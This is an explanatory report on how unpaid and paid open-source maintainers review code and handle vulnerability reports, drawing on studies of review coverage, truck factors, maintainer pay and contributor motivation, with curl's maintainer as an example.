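# Volunteer open-source maintainers as reviewers of critical software, and what their record predicts for reviewing AI-produced code

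## What do maintainers do, and who checks open-source code before people rely on it?

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read its source code, change it, share it and use it for any purpose. Source code is the text that programmers write and a machine turns into a running program. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) adds that a licence may not stop anyone from selling copies or using the program in a business. Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, many of them unpaid, therefore check code that strangers and large companies rely on. They now also judge code that AI tools write and flaws that AI tools find.

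Programmers seldom write a whole program themselves. They add ready-made packages, called dependencies, that the program needs in order to work. Packages have dependencies of their own, so a company that picks a handful may end up with hundreds. Black Duck, a firm that sells code audits, examined 947 commercial codebases between November 2024 and October 2025, many of them for mergers. According to the firm's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), 98% contained open-source code, and the average application had 1,180 open-source components.

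Most people who deal with an open-source project only use it. Contributors propose changes or report problems. Maintainers have the authority to accept changes into the project and publish its releases, though Nadia Eghbal, who researches the economics of open source, noted in Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* (2019) that the term has no universal definition. Eghbal compares maintainers to air traffic controllers for thousands of lightly involved users. Maintainers have to fit new features and planning around bug reports, questions and requests, which arrive whether or not anyone has time for them. Users of Godot, a game engine then said to have two core developers, opened 9,471 reports and requests in 2018, about 182 a week.

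Some maintainers are paid for this work. When Eghbal wrote, Google and Facebook each backed well-known projects that a few people maintained. The published rules for proposing, reviewing and releasing code are generally the same for paid and unpaid people.

### The path of one change

Suppose a programmer finds that a small package for reading image files crashes on some of them. The steps that follow are the usual ones on GitHub, a website that hosts the code of many open-source projects.

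The programmer copies the project's repository, the online store of its code and every past change. They correct the fault in the copy and open a pull request, a proposed code change for a maintainer to accept or reject. Everyone can see the changed lines, the explanation and the discussion, but nobody is required to look at them. Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?* tells newcomers that many projects have more incoming requests than people to handle them, and that a proposal may never get an answer. It also says contributors are responsible for whatever they submit with the help of AI tools.

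In many projects, a server then runs automated tests, which give the program prepared inputs and compare its output with the expected results. The tests catch changes that break something an earlier contributor thought to test, but a new kind of mistake or a deliberately planted flaw can pass all of them. The maintainer sees whether the tests passed and has no duty to find out what they don't cover.

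The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change and may try it out. The reviewer sees the lines that the author added and removed, can open the rest of the code to see what those lines affect, and decides how much of this to do. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a great many of the world's servers, has unusually exact rules about what a review means. Under *Submitting patches*, part of the kernel's documentation, a person who adds a "Reviewed-by" line to a change states that they have examined it technically, sent their concerns to the author, found the answers satisfactory, and know of no issue that should keep the change out. They expressly do not guarantee that it will work. Any interested person who has done the review may add this line. A weaker mark, "Acked-by", records approval and may cover only the part of a change that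 touches the approver's own area.

Accepting a contribution requires commit access, the permission to change a project's code directly. Someone who has it can usually also make their own changes without review, unless the project has a rule against it. Projects differ greatly in how they grant it. Debian, a long-established collection of free software, has had candidates read a manual, find a mentor and meet a maintainer in person to prove their identity. Dominic Tarr, who wrote a popular JavaScript package called event-stream, gave commit access to a stranger who asked by email, and the stranger added code meant to steal bitcoin wallets. Eghbal points out that Tarr was following advice common among JavaScript programmers at the time, who shared access freely to spread the work.

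To release a new version, a maintainer gives it a number and uploads it to a registry, a service from which other programmers' tools download packages. The registry holds its own copy, which can differ from the code in the repository. Nasif Imtiaz and Laurie Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, studied the most downloaded packages in four registries and found that 20.1% of 24,944 updates contained at least one file that was missing from the public repository. The share was about 34% in the main registries for JavaScript and Python and 1.9% in the one for Rust. Most of these files have an innocent origin, because build tools generate them from the public code or a maintainer uploads leftover files by accident. But attackers have exploited this difference before, and a person who reads only the repository will not see the extra files.

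Many users get open-source software from a distribution, such as Debian, which packages code from the original projects and ships it to users. Debian's packagers can read the full source code of what they package, and Debian's *Managing Packages* lists the minimum checks they should do before an upload. They should run a program that looks for packaging errors, install the new version and check that it works, upgrade from the old version, and rebuild the package from a fresh copy. Comparing the new version with the previous one is optional. Archive administrators review packages that are new to Debian, but updates to existing packages normally go first to "unstable", the development version, where software processes them automatically. Updates to the stable release get closer attention, because its managers ask for a comparison of the old and new source code and decide whether to accept the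 update.

Even these checks depend on volunteers' willingness to do them. Under Debian's constitution, developers are volunteers, and no one is obliged to work for the project, even on a task it has assigned to them (Debian, 2022).

The company that finally installs the package may not know it has done so. Black Duck found 84% of the components in its audits automatically, for example by reading the lists of packages that programmers had declared. It found the other 16% only through deeper analysis, because somebody had copied the code in by hand or received it inside another supplier's product. Declared components can also escape notice, since many are dependencies of dependencies that no developer at the company explicitly chose, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software*. Tim Mackey of Black Duck told the same outlet that development teams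 tend to choose a dependency once and not watch it afterwards. The company is free to read all the code, but would need a large staff to do so because an average application has more than a thousand components.

The company cannot normally hold the maintainers to account either. Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License*, a very common licence, offers software "as is", without warranty, and frees its authors from liability for any claim or damage arising from it. Other open-source licences carry similar terms. After the event-stream theft came to light, one user told Tarr that publishing a free package makes its author responsible for it. Many people share that moral view, but the licence gives it no legal force. Maintainers normally owe their users nothing legally, although European law has begun to place duties on companies that sell products containing such code.

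### The path of one vulnerability report

An ordinary bug, such as the crash on certain images, can go on the project's public list of problems. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, such as one that lets an outsider take over a computer when it opens a specially prepared image. Reporting it publicly would tell attackers about it before anyone had fixed it. In its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, therefore recommends reporting vulnerabilities privately.

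The researcher writes to a private address or uses a private form on GitHub. A small team receives the report, and in a project with one to five maintainers, that team may be the maintainers themselves. OpenSSF advises them to confirm receipt within a day or two. They then triage the report, deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. They need to know which versions are affected and what steps produce the fault, and they try to reproduce it. The report may turn out to describe intended behavior, an ordinary bug or a request for a new feature. A fault counts as a vulnerability if it lets someone read data they should not see, alter data or rights they should not control, or put the service out of action. A false report can take as much triage work as a real one, because the maintainers have to check it to find out that it is false.

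If the flaw is real, the researcher and the maintainer agree on an embargo, a period during which they keep it secret. A mailing list shared by Linux distributions allows 14 days at most, the American coordination centre CERT/CC publishes after 45 days even if no fix exists, and Google allows 90 days. These deadlines exist because suppliers without one have often left their users exposed. They apply to both volunteers with day jobs and company security departments, though researchers will often give more time to a maintainer who keeps in touch.

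The maintainers then write the fix in private. OpenSSF warns that few people can comment on a private change, so the fix may miss part of the problem or break something else. An urgent security fix can therefore reach users after fewer people have looked at it than at a spelling correction made in public. When OpenSSF wrote its guide, the private copies that GitHub offers for this work also lacked access to automated test services, so maintainers had to run the tests on their own machines.

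Meanwhile the maintainers or the researcher ask for a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone who discusses the flaw can be sure they mean the same one. The CVE Program, which describes itself in *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) as a voluntary, community-driven effort, authorises organisations to assign the numbers. The catalogue covers commercial as well as open-source software, and it is growing fast. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 entries for 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 by 13 November.

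On the agreed day, the maintainers publish the fixed version and a notice that names the flaw, the affected versions and usually the finder. OpenSSF sees little use in holding back the details, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions and work out how to exploit the flaw. From then on, safety depends on how quickly users install the update, and a company that does not know it has the package has no reason to read the notice.

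Most licences do not require a maintainer to take any of these steps, and the researcher can publish without them. The researcher is normally unpaid, though some organisations run a bug bounty, a cash reward for reporting a real vulnerability. OpenSSF considers it improper to demand money outside such a scheme.

### Readable code and code that someone has read

The licence guarantees only that people can read the code. Imtiaz and Williams tried to find out whether anyone had read a given change. Using data from the second half of 2021, they took up to ten recent updates of each of the thousand most downloaded packages in the four registries. Their program traced each changed line to the commit that introduced it, then looked for signs of a second person: a review on GitHub, a pull request accepted by someone other than its author, a change that one account wrote and another committed, or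 the mark of an outside review tool.

Of the 24,610 updates Imtiaz and Williams could measure, 11.0% had been fully reviewed and 36.5% had not been reviewed at all. In the median update, 27.2% of the changed code had been reviewed. The median was 52.7% for Python packages and 5.9% for JavaScript packages, though for JavaScript the program could often see only part of the code. Updates tended to have either a lot of review or very little. Imtiaz and Williams attribute the low end to small teams, where maintainers review code from outsiders but not their own or their colleagues' code. Packages from Google, Amazon's cloud business and a few other large organisations tended to be fully reviewed. Paid staff may make review easier, but the study did not record who was paid, so it can't show whether this is the reason.

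The study may have overcounted reviews. About 40% of the changes it counted as reviewed qualified only because two different accounts had handled them, and a maintainer can accept a pull request with one click, without reading it. The study may also have missed some reviews, because a colleague can read a change without leaving a trace on GitHub.

It is even harder to know whether the reviewer could have spotted the flaw. A GitHub review shows which account approved a change and when, but not how long the person looked or whether they knew enough about, say, memory errors in image decoders to recognise one. Kernel maintainers rely on knowing the reviewers personally, so a "Reviewed-by" line helps a change most when it comes from someone they know to understand the area and to read carefully. A company choosing among a thousand packages does not know the reviewers in this way.

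The best-known argument for trusting open code anyway comes from the programmer Eric Raymond's essay on the early development of Linux, *Release Early, Release Often*. Raymond argued that, with a large enough base of testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone." The more famous short form is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," which Raymond named Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Torvalds corrected an earlier wording because the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and he thought finding it was the bigger challenge.

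Raymond argues that each user puts a program to a slightly different use and brings different skills, so each additional user raises the chance that someone's skills match a given bug. In his view, users can search for bugs at the same time with little need to coordinate. They also select themselves, since only someone who cares about the program and has learned how it works will submit a reasonable fix.

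Linus's law describes people who run a program, notice that it misbehaves and look for the cause. Many vulnerabilities cause no trouble in normal use, so someone has to go looking for them. Raymond accepted that the law could turn out to be false. He argued that if it were, a system as complex as Linux, with so many people working on it, should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. Linux's long running times without a crash are good evidence about crashes but much weaker evidence about security holes. Raymond also put no number on "enough", so it is easy to explain away any flaw that stays hidden for years as a case of too few eyeballs. Researchers have since tried to test the law by comparing the number of people who worked on a piece of code with the number of flaws in it.

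## How few people maintain widely used software, and how many of them are unpaid?

Linus's law depends on many people looking at a program, but most open-source projects have a single maintainer. Josh Bressers, who writes at Open Source Security, counted maintainers in August 2025 using ecosyste.ms, a non-profit database of open-source packages that then tracked 11.8 million projects. About 7 million had one maintainer. The database had no maintainer count for about 4 million more, which leaves fewer than a million with two or more known maintainers.

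Many of these projects have hardly any users, so the total is a poor guide to the software companies rely on. Bressers therefore looked separately at npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. About 13,000 npm packages had more than a million downloads in a month, and about half of them had one maintainer. The pattern changed only among the ten packages with over a billion downloads, nine of which had more than one maintainer. Download counts overstate the number of users, because a company's servers may fetch the same package every time they rebuild a program. The counts are still a fair sign that other software needs the package.

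### What it means to be a listed maintainer

For npm, the maintainers in the database are the accounts that can publish a new version of a package. Such an account may belong to someone who doesn't read the code, such as a founder who left years ago but kept the right to publish, or to a company whose release system uploads whatever its staff have approved. The number of accounts can therefore be lower than the number of reviewers, as when a package with one listed publisher has three people reviewing its pull requests on GitHub, or higher, as when a package lists five publishers but has nobody active.

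One person can also maintain many packages. Bressers found about 900,000 people behind npm's 4 million single-maintainer packages, an average of four or five each. In *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development*, a 2026 survey of 75 npm developers, 21 respondents were associated with more than 20 packages and six with just one. One person can maintain hundreds because a package can be tiny. Some contain a single short function, and a programmer can split one project into many packages and publish them all from the same repository. *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations* (Zimmermann, 2020) reported that the repository of Babel, a tool for converting JavaScript code, held 286 packages. Someone who works this way alone is the only listed maintainer of every package. They have to divide their attention among all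 of them, and an attacker who takes over their account can publish new versions of them all.

Zimmermann tried to estimate more closely how many people can accept changes. Zimmermann started with 2.5 million packages on GitHub, dropped the smallest, and kept only those that at least two actively maintained projects with different owners depended on, with one package per repository. This left about 50,000 packages in several programming languages, 18% of which had just one contributor of any kind.

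A third of the 50,000 packages belonged to organisations with at least two public members, so a colleague could probably step in if the maintainer vanished. GitHub does not publish who has commit access, so for the rest Zimmermann counted the people who could be assigned tasks in each project. Only a third of these packages had two or more. By these figures, about 45% of the 50,000 packages had one maintainer, close to what Bressers found for popular npm packages five years later. Zimmermann thought the method more likely to overcount maintainers than to undercount them, because someone who can be assigned a task may not be able to publish a release.

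### The truck factor

People who have the right to publish a package do not necessarily know how its code works. To measure how many people do, researchers estimate the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without anyone who knows its code. Concern about depending on a few people dates back to at least 1994, when an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology told the Python mailing list about a meeting where the main objection to using Python, then a young programming language, was its dependence on its creator, Guido van Rossum.

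Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, devised a way to estimate the number from a project's recorded history. Their program lists the source files, merges the different names and addresses that one person has used, and gives each person a score for each file they have worked on:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the person created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes they have made to it, AC is the number made by other people, and ln is the natural logarithm. Creating a file raises the score as much as six or seven later changes, and other people's changes lower it slowly. The weights come from earlier experiments by other researchers.

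Suppose the small image package has ten source files and three programmers, Ana, Ben and Chloe. Ana created the first file and has changed it 20 times, and Ben has changed it five times. Ana's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 3.280 − 0.575, or about 7.10. Ben's is 3.293 + 0.820 − 0.977, or about 3.14. The program divides each score by the highest score for that file. It counts a person as an author if this ratio is above 0.75 and the score itself is at least 3.293. Ben's ratio is 0.44, so Ana is the only author. Ana also created the second file, but she has changed it four times and Ben has changed it 12 times. Ana scores 4.22 and Ben scores 4.74. Ana's ratio is 0.89, so both are authors.

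Suppose the same calculation makes Ana an author of seven files, Ben of three and Chloe of one, and only the second file has two authors. The program first removes Ana, who has the most files, which leaves four of the ten files with an author. Avelino and colleagues assume that a project is in serious trouble once fewer than half its files have an author, so the program stops there and gives a truck factor of 1. If Ben had done enough work on two more of Ana's files to count as their co-author, six files would still have an author after Ana left. The program would then remove Ben too, leaving only Chloe's file with an author, and the truck factor would be 2.

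The result depends heavily on which files the program includes. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Apple computers, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers counted the thousands of short installation recipes from outsiders, and 2 when they left the recipes out. The formula also ignores dates, so somebody who wrote a file ten years ago and has forgotten it can still count as its author. It ignores review too, so a person who carefully reads every change but writes none does not count. When the researchers surveyed developers, 84% of those who gave valid answers agreed at least partly that the program had picked out the main authors, but only 53% were at least partly positive about the truck factor itself.

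Even with these faults, the estimates are worryingly low. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to 1,932 popular GitHub projects. The truck factor was 1 for 57% of them and 2 for another 25%. Fewer than 6% had a truck factor above 5, and the highest was 26, for the software behind the online-course provider edX.

The largest study, *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024), covered 36,464 GitHub projects, each with at least ten contributors and two years of history. Nearly 90% had lost all their key developers at some point, and most had depended on only one. Of the projects that lost them all, 27% later gained a new key developer, nearly always just one. The 2019 study found such losses in only 16% of projects, and 41% of those recovered.

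Popular projects probably do find successors more easily, but part of the gap comes from how the two studies defined a departure. In 2019 the researchers treated a developer as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's latest change, so a project in which everybody stopped at once did not count as a loss. Nourry and colleagues treated a developer as gone after a year without a change, so a small, finished package can look like an abandoned one. A year without a change doesn't always mean a developer has left, since 18% of the key developers in the 2019 study had at some point returned after a longer break. The 90% figure therefore overestimates how often projects fail, but both studies support the claim that one person usually holds most of the knowledge.

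### How few people write the most used code

Truck factors describe one project at a time. Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School and colleagues worked with the Linux Foundation, an industry body that hosts many large projects, on censuses of the open-source packages that companies build into their products. According to the Linux Foundation, one dataset from the second census, published in March 2022, showed that 136 developers had written more than 80% of the lines added to the top 50 packages. The foundation's *Open Source Usage Trends and Security Challenges Revealed in New Study* reports that the third census again found that a handful of contributors develop much of the most widely used software. Both findings concern people who write code, some of whom may have no authority to accept other people's changes.

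Nagle, Manuel Hoffmann and Yanuo Zhou have also estimated how the economic value of open source divides among developers. They estimate that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, and that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every company that uses a package had to write its own version. According to The Decoder's *Study*, about 3,000 people, 5% of the developers in the data, account for 96% of the $8.8 trillion and more than 93% of the $4.15 billion.

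The $8.8 trillion is a very generous measure of value, because companies that lost a free package would often share or buy a replacement instead of each writing one. The concentration is almost as strong in the smaller sum, so it hardly depends on which measure is used. The researchers attribute it partly to the same few people contributing to many repositories. There are probably more than 3,000 important developers, because the study leaves out operating systems and so omits the thousands of people who work on Linux.

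### How many maintainers are unpaid

The most quoted figure on pay comes from Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Grams reported in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* that 60% of the maintainers in Tidelift's 2024 survey called themselves unpaid hobbyists, the same share as in the previous survey. That 60% consists of the 16% of respondents who did not want pay and the 44% who would have appreciated it. Another 24% earned some of their income from maintaining projects, and 12% earned most or all of it.

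In the same Tidelift survey, 60% of respondents regarded themselves as unpaid. A later question asked where their maintainer income came from and allowed several answers, and only 47% chose "I don't get paid to maintain projects", as Grams reported in *Who's paying the maintainers?* Some people evidently receive a little money, for example through donations, and still think of themselves as unpaid. *Despite increasing demands, most maintainers still don't get paid for their work* reports that 20% of the self-described unpaid maintainers in Tidelift's late 2022 survey had some income from the work. It is therefore fair to say that nearly half receive nothing or that 60% regard themselves as unpaid, but not that 60% receive nothing.

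Tidelift analysed answers from 437 people who maintained at least one project, according to *Opinionated summary of Tidelift State of Open Source Maintainer report*, a forum post that quotes the full document. Of these, 48% were in Europe and 38% in North America. About 30% were Tidelift's own partners, so the survey was far from a random sample of the world's maintainers. Having so many partners probably lowers the unpaid share, but maintainers who resent working for nothing may have been more likely to answer, which would raise it. The surveys agree with one another. In *Finding #2*, Grams (2021) reported from nearly 400 answers that almost half of maintainers were volunteers and that 27% were paid by their employers for the work. By 2024 the share paid by employers was 24%, a difference that may be due to chance.

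Unpaid maintainers usually earn a salary from another job. Nearly three-quarters of respondents to the Tidelift surveys and to a separate 2020 survey of contributors had full-time jobs, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers*. Maintenance has to fit around those jobs, and 78% of the unpaid hobbyists in Tidelift's 2024 survey spent ten hours a week or less on it.

### The Linux kernel and other large projects

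Tidelift's survey gives equal weight to the maintainer of a minor package and to someone who accepts hundreds of changes to Linux. In a very different result from the survey's, the news site LWN matched Linux kernel changes to their authors' employers in 2007 and showed that most kernel developers were paid. Many people at the time still believed that volunteers did most of the work.

*Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) repeated the analysis for the kernel version released in February 2026. That version contained 14,344 changes by 2,141 developers, who worked for at least 227 employers. People with no employer wrote 3.9% of the changes, and people whose employer Corbet did not know wrote 9.8%. Even if everyone in the unknown group was a volunteer, volunteers wrote less than 14% of the changes.

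Volunteers play a still smaller part in accepting changes. A kernel maintainer who accepts someone else's change adds a "Signed-off-by" line to it. Maintainers with no employer added 1.6% of these lines, and those with an unknown employer added 3.1%. These figures make it unlikely that the kernel relies mainly on unpaid reviewers, although some of the remaining work may also be unpaid, since an engineer at Intel or Google may review code in their own time.

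Even with pay, the work is unevenly spread. Five people added about a quarter of the sign-offs, and one reviewer, Charles Keepax, put their name to 310 changes in a 70-day cycle, more than four a day. The number of developers submitting changes for review keeps growing and reached a record 2,652 for version 7.2 in August 2026, according to the software firm BayLibre.

Other company-backed projects, such as Google's and Amazon's own packages, also have paid maintainers. However, not all large projects pay their developers. Debian is among the largest, and its developers are volunteers, although employers may pay some of them for their time.

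### Which critical projects are unpaid

The package counts do not record pay, and Tidelift's percentages do not account for how much other software depends on each maintainer. The best link between the two is the finding in Tidelift's 2024 survey that 61% of unpaid maintainers worked alone, compared with 26% of paid ones. These shares imply that about four in five of the lone maintainers in the survey were unpaid.

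If the same proportion held for the roughly 6,500 npm packages that have a million monthly downloads and one maintainer, about 5,000 of them would depend on someone who regards the work as an unpaid hobby. This is a rough guess, because popular packages may attract more money than others. The number of maintainers would be smaller than 5,000, since many maintain several packages.

The critical projects most likely to be unpaid are therefore small libraries that belong to no company and reach most of their users as dependencies of dependencies. Typically, one person with another job maintains each library in a few hours a week. Grams doubts that pay alone explains the difference in team size, since larger projects may find both money and helpers more easily.

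A maintainer who works alone, for whatever reason, has no colleague to review their changes. SLSA, a set of security standards for software projects, treats having several maintainers as good practice, but it had to drop compulsory two-person review from version 1.0 because so many projects have only one maintainer.

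## Why do people maintain software without pay?

Unpaid contributors mostly say that they enjoy programming, learn from it and use the software themselves. Many also want to help others or give back for the free software they use. These are better reasons to write new code than to review a stranger's pull request or check a security report, and contributors spend little of their time on those two tasks.

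### What contributors say

Lakhani and Wolf (2005), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, surveyed 684 developers from 287 projects on SourceForge, a code-hosting website that predates GitHub, in late 2001 and spring 2002. Each developer chose up to three statements that best explained why they contributed to a particular project. About 60% were volunteers. Lakhani and Wolf counted the others as paid, either because they received money for the project or because a supervisor knew they worked on it in office hours. They left out projects with only one listed developer, so their results are weak evidence about people who maintain a package alone.

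*The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) repeated questions from this and two other early surveys to see what had changed. It surveyed 242 contributors in June and July 2020, recruited mostly through social media and personal contacts. Of those who described their pay, 61% were unpaid. Respondents said how far they agreed with each of 21 possible reasons for contributing.

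The third large survey was the 2020 Free and Open-Source Software (FOSS) Contributor Survey. The researchers invited contributors to widely used projects and also let anyone else take part (Nagle, Wheeler and colleagues, 2020, *FOSSコントリビューター調査レポート(2020年度版)*, the Japanese edition of the survey report). They analysed answers from 1,196 people, though many skipped some questions. Slightly under half of those who answered the question about pay were unpaid. Respondents ranked ten reasons for contributing, and the researchers counted how often each reason came in someone's top three. The counts imply that about 540 people ranked the reasons.

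| Place | Lakhani and Wolf, volunteers only | Gerosa and colleagues, all respondents | Nagle and colleagues, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code is stimulating to write (46%) | Improving skills | Needing a feature or fix (278 people) |
| 2 | Improving skills (46%) | Intellectual stimulation | Enjoying learning (276) |
| 3 | Needing the software outside work (37%) | Sharing knowledge | Wanting creative or enjoyable work (222) |
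| 4 | Believing source code should be open (35%) | Having fun writing programs | Feeling that users should contribute (205) |
| 5 | Feeling obliged to give something back (30%) | Enjoying helping others | Believing in the mission of free software (184) |

Learning and the pleasure of programming rank near the top in every survey. The surveys differ most on people's own need for the software. It came first in the survey by Nagle and colleagues, but needing the software for work came twelfth of 21 reasons in the one by Gerosa and colleagues. Among the reasons listed in both that survey and Lakhani and Wolf's earlier one, it fell from third to seventh. Gerosa and colleagues concluded that fewer people now contribute to meet their own needs.

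The question format probably explains part of the difference. People can agree with any number of pleasant statements, but when they rank them, they have to put some below others. Nagle and colleagues also invited people from widely used projects, who may be more likely to depend on the code at work. The decline that Gerosa and colleagues report is therefore doubtful.

Many contributors believe in free software, but far fewer are hostile to companies that keep their code private. In the survey by Gerosa and colleagues, 80% of respondents agreed that source code should be open. Only 11% of Lakhani and Wolf's respondents said they contributed because they wanted to defeat proprietary software.

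In the 2020 survey, 326 people ranked pay among their bottom three reasons for contributing, more than ranked any other reason there. Even paid contributors tended to rank it that low. Money may still matter to them. Nagle and colleagues point out that most respondents had full-time jobs, so their basic needs were probably already met.

None of the three questionnaires listed a sense of duty to the users of one's own project as a possible reason. The nearest choices were enjoying helping others and feeling obliged to contribute because one uses free software. Neither clearly fits a maintainer who dislikes security work but does it because companies would suffer otherwise. The surveys therefore can't show how common this sense of duty is, although it may matter a great deal for review.

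### How the reasons change with experience

Gerosa and colleagues also asked people to explain in their own words why they had started contributing and why they continued. The most common reason for starting was a need of their own, given by 29%, but only 22% gave it as a reason to continue. The share citing fun rose from 9% for starting to 19% for continuing, helping others from 18% to 27%, and giving something back from 13% to 18%. The share citing belief in free software fell from 13% to 9%.

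Reasons for contributing changed considerably among the 65 respondents with at least 15 years' experience. Ten had started in order to help others, and 22 continued for that reason. Five had started for pay, and 16 continued for it. People with three years' experience or less more often mentioned fun, learning and their careers.

Long-serving contributors are more likely than newcomers to be maintainers, so their answers are more useful here. But people gave their reasons for starting and for continuing in the same survey, and they may have misremembered why they started, in some cases decades earlier. The survey also missed everyone who had left, including people who made the one repair they needed and had no other reason to stay, and people who wanted to help but could not afford to continue without pay.

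### Which jobs people want to do

Programming can be absorbing. In Lakhani and Wolf's survey, 73% of respondents said they always or frequently lost track of time while programming, and 62% found their project at least as creative as anything else they had done. Volunteers and paid developers gave similar answers. Tidelift's *Maintainers want to do creative work that matters and makes an impact*, based on a survey in late 2022, makes much the same point about maintainers.

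But maintainers also have to do work that contributors would rather spend less time on. Nagle and colleagues asked contributors how they divided their time among eight activities and how they would like to divide it. Contributors spent most of their time writing or improving code. They wanted more time for new code and new ideas, and less for upkeep, administration, and reporting and documenting bugs. Maintainers and core developers, the people most involved in a project, spent more time than occasional contributors on upkeep and administration.

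The eight activities did not include answering users' questions or reviewing code. Respondents entered these under "other", along with tasks such as managing the project's community, and spent about 5% of their time on all of them combined. The true figure may be higher, because some people may have counted review as upkeep. The average also includes many contributors who have no authority to accept changes and so have less reason to review them.

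Contributors nevertheless want others to do this work. When they decide whether to join a project, 80% consider it very or extremely important that its maintainers respond quickly. A review also teaches the contributor more directly than it teaches the reviewer. Lakhani and Wolf describe how contributors become better programmers when other developers find faults in their code and suggest improvements. The wish to learn is therefore a strong reason to submit code for review but a weaker reason to review it, especially for a maintainer who has seen the same mistake many times.

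Some motives favour review. About a fifth of the volunteers in Lakhani and Wolf's survey said they liked working with their team, and a person who enjoys helping others may enjoy guiding a newcomer through a first pull request. According to a Linux Foundation infographic on security practices, 39% of maintainers and core contributors manually review source code, a substantial minority of the people best placed to do it.

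Security gets even less time than the mixed group of tasks that includes review. In the 2020 survey, contributors spent an average of 2.27% of their time responding to security issues, a figure the Linux Foundation (2020) also gave in its announcement of the results. The Japanese translators note that the report's appendix gives 2.83%. For someone who contributes ten hours a week, that is 14 to 17 minutes. Ideally, contributors would have spent only 0.06 percentage points more of their time on security, or 0.43 points more according to the appendix.

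One respondent called security "a soul-withering chore" and another called it "an insufferably boring procedural hindrance" (*Open Source Developers Say Securing Their Code Is 'Insufferably Boring' and 'Soul-Withering'*). Lack of training may add to this dislike. About 86% of respondents had formal training in software development, but only 40% had any in writing secure software.

Respondents cared about security but preferred that others find and fix the flaws. Asked what outside help would be most useful to their projects, many chose fixes for bugs and security flaws, free security audits, and simple ways to add security checks to their automated tests. Nagle and colleagues doubted that offering contributors money to focus on security would change much by itself, though they thought it might help small projects that were short of people.

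Paid contributors seem to spend more time on some of the less popular work. In the 2020 survey, they spent considerably more time on administration than unpaid contributors did. Tidelift's *Paid maintainers do more maintenance and documentation work than unpaid maintainers* reports a similar difference from its 2024 survey. This may be because employers can assign dull tasks, but paid contributors also tend to work more hours and may work on larger projects that need more administration. The surveys do not separate these explanations.

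### Whether people with strong motives do more work

Lakhani and Wolf compared their respondents' motives with the hours each had worked on a project in the past week. A feeling of creativity had the strongest positive link with hours, about twice as strong as the link with pay or with liking the team. All the factors in their calculation together accounted for only 18% of the variation in hours, and the rest had other causes or came from errors in measurement.

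The newest study, *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026), combines many such surveys. It reviewed 41 studies and based its main analysis on 9,632 people. Eighteen of the 29 groups in that analysis contributed to open-source software, and the others took part in related activities such as citizen science and online contests. The study separated people's intention to keep contributing from their effort, which the original studies measured in hours, self-ratings or recorded contributions.

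On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one, the wish to help others had a correlation of 0.53 with the intention to continue but only 0.21 with effort. For enjoyment, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.24. For money, both were 0.25. A correlation of 0.21 means that the wish to help others can account for only about 4% of the differences in effort.

Omidmand and Nosratabadi suggest that time explains much of the gap. An employer sets aside hours for the work, but a volunteer has to fit it around other commitments. People may also exaggerate admirable motives in surveys. The gap may be wider for motives such as enjoyment and helping others than for money, reputation and career, but the evidence for this is fairly weak because it depends partly on one unusually high result from a dissertation. Still, a volunteer's sincere promise to keep maintaining a package is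 a poor guide to how much work they will do.

Reputation may matter more than people admit. Only 38 people in the 2020 survey put recognition from their peers in their top three reasons. Yet Omidmand and Nosratabadi found that, on platforms that publicly display points, ranks or similar marks of status, people who cared about reputation worked more. They count GitHub among these platforms. They found no such link on other platforms, but their data included only three groups from those. Careful review may earn little reputation if a platform makes new code more visible than the faults a reviewer kept out.

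Omidmand and Nosratabadi found no sign that paying volunteers spoils their enjoyment, which is an older worry. People who received or valued money reported slightly more enjoyment than others, though this may be because companies hire volunteers who already like the work. Most of the studies they combined questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether a motive caused the work or the work strengthened the motive. To learn how pay affects enjoyment, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they began to receive it. The studies also did not examine the quality of contributions, so they can't show whether any motive produces careful review.

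### Daniel Stenberg and curl

Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish programmer, has worked on curl both as a hobby and as a job. He leads the project, a tool and code library that much software uses to transfer data over the internet. In *Daniel Stenberg*, an autobiographical essay for the Open Source Initiative, he recalls that curl was a hundred lines of code in 1996. By then he had already spent years of his spare time writing games and demonstrations for a Commodore 64 home computer.

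Stenberg worked on curl as a hobby for more than two decades while employed elsewhere, including at Mozilla. On 2 February 2019 he joined wolfSSL, a company that sells support for curl, to work on it full time. In *Five year full time curl anniversary* he calls this his "definition of living the dream". In *How I do it*, Stenberg (2025) says he still regards curl as both his job and his hobby. He works 50 to 55 hours in a normal week, and describes sitting down again late in the evening to fix bugs and review pull requests until one in the morning.

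Stenberg reviews code in what many people would call free time, and he says he loves the work. He evidently still enjoyed it after he began to be paid. But he described these evenings at a time when he could also spend his working day on curl, which most unpaid maintainers cannot do.

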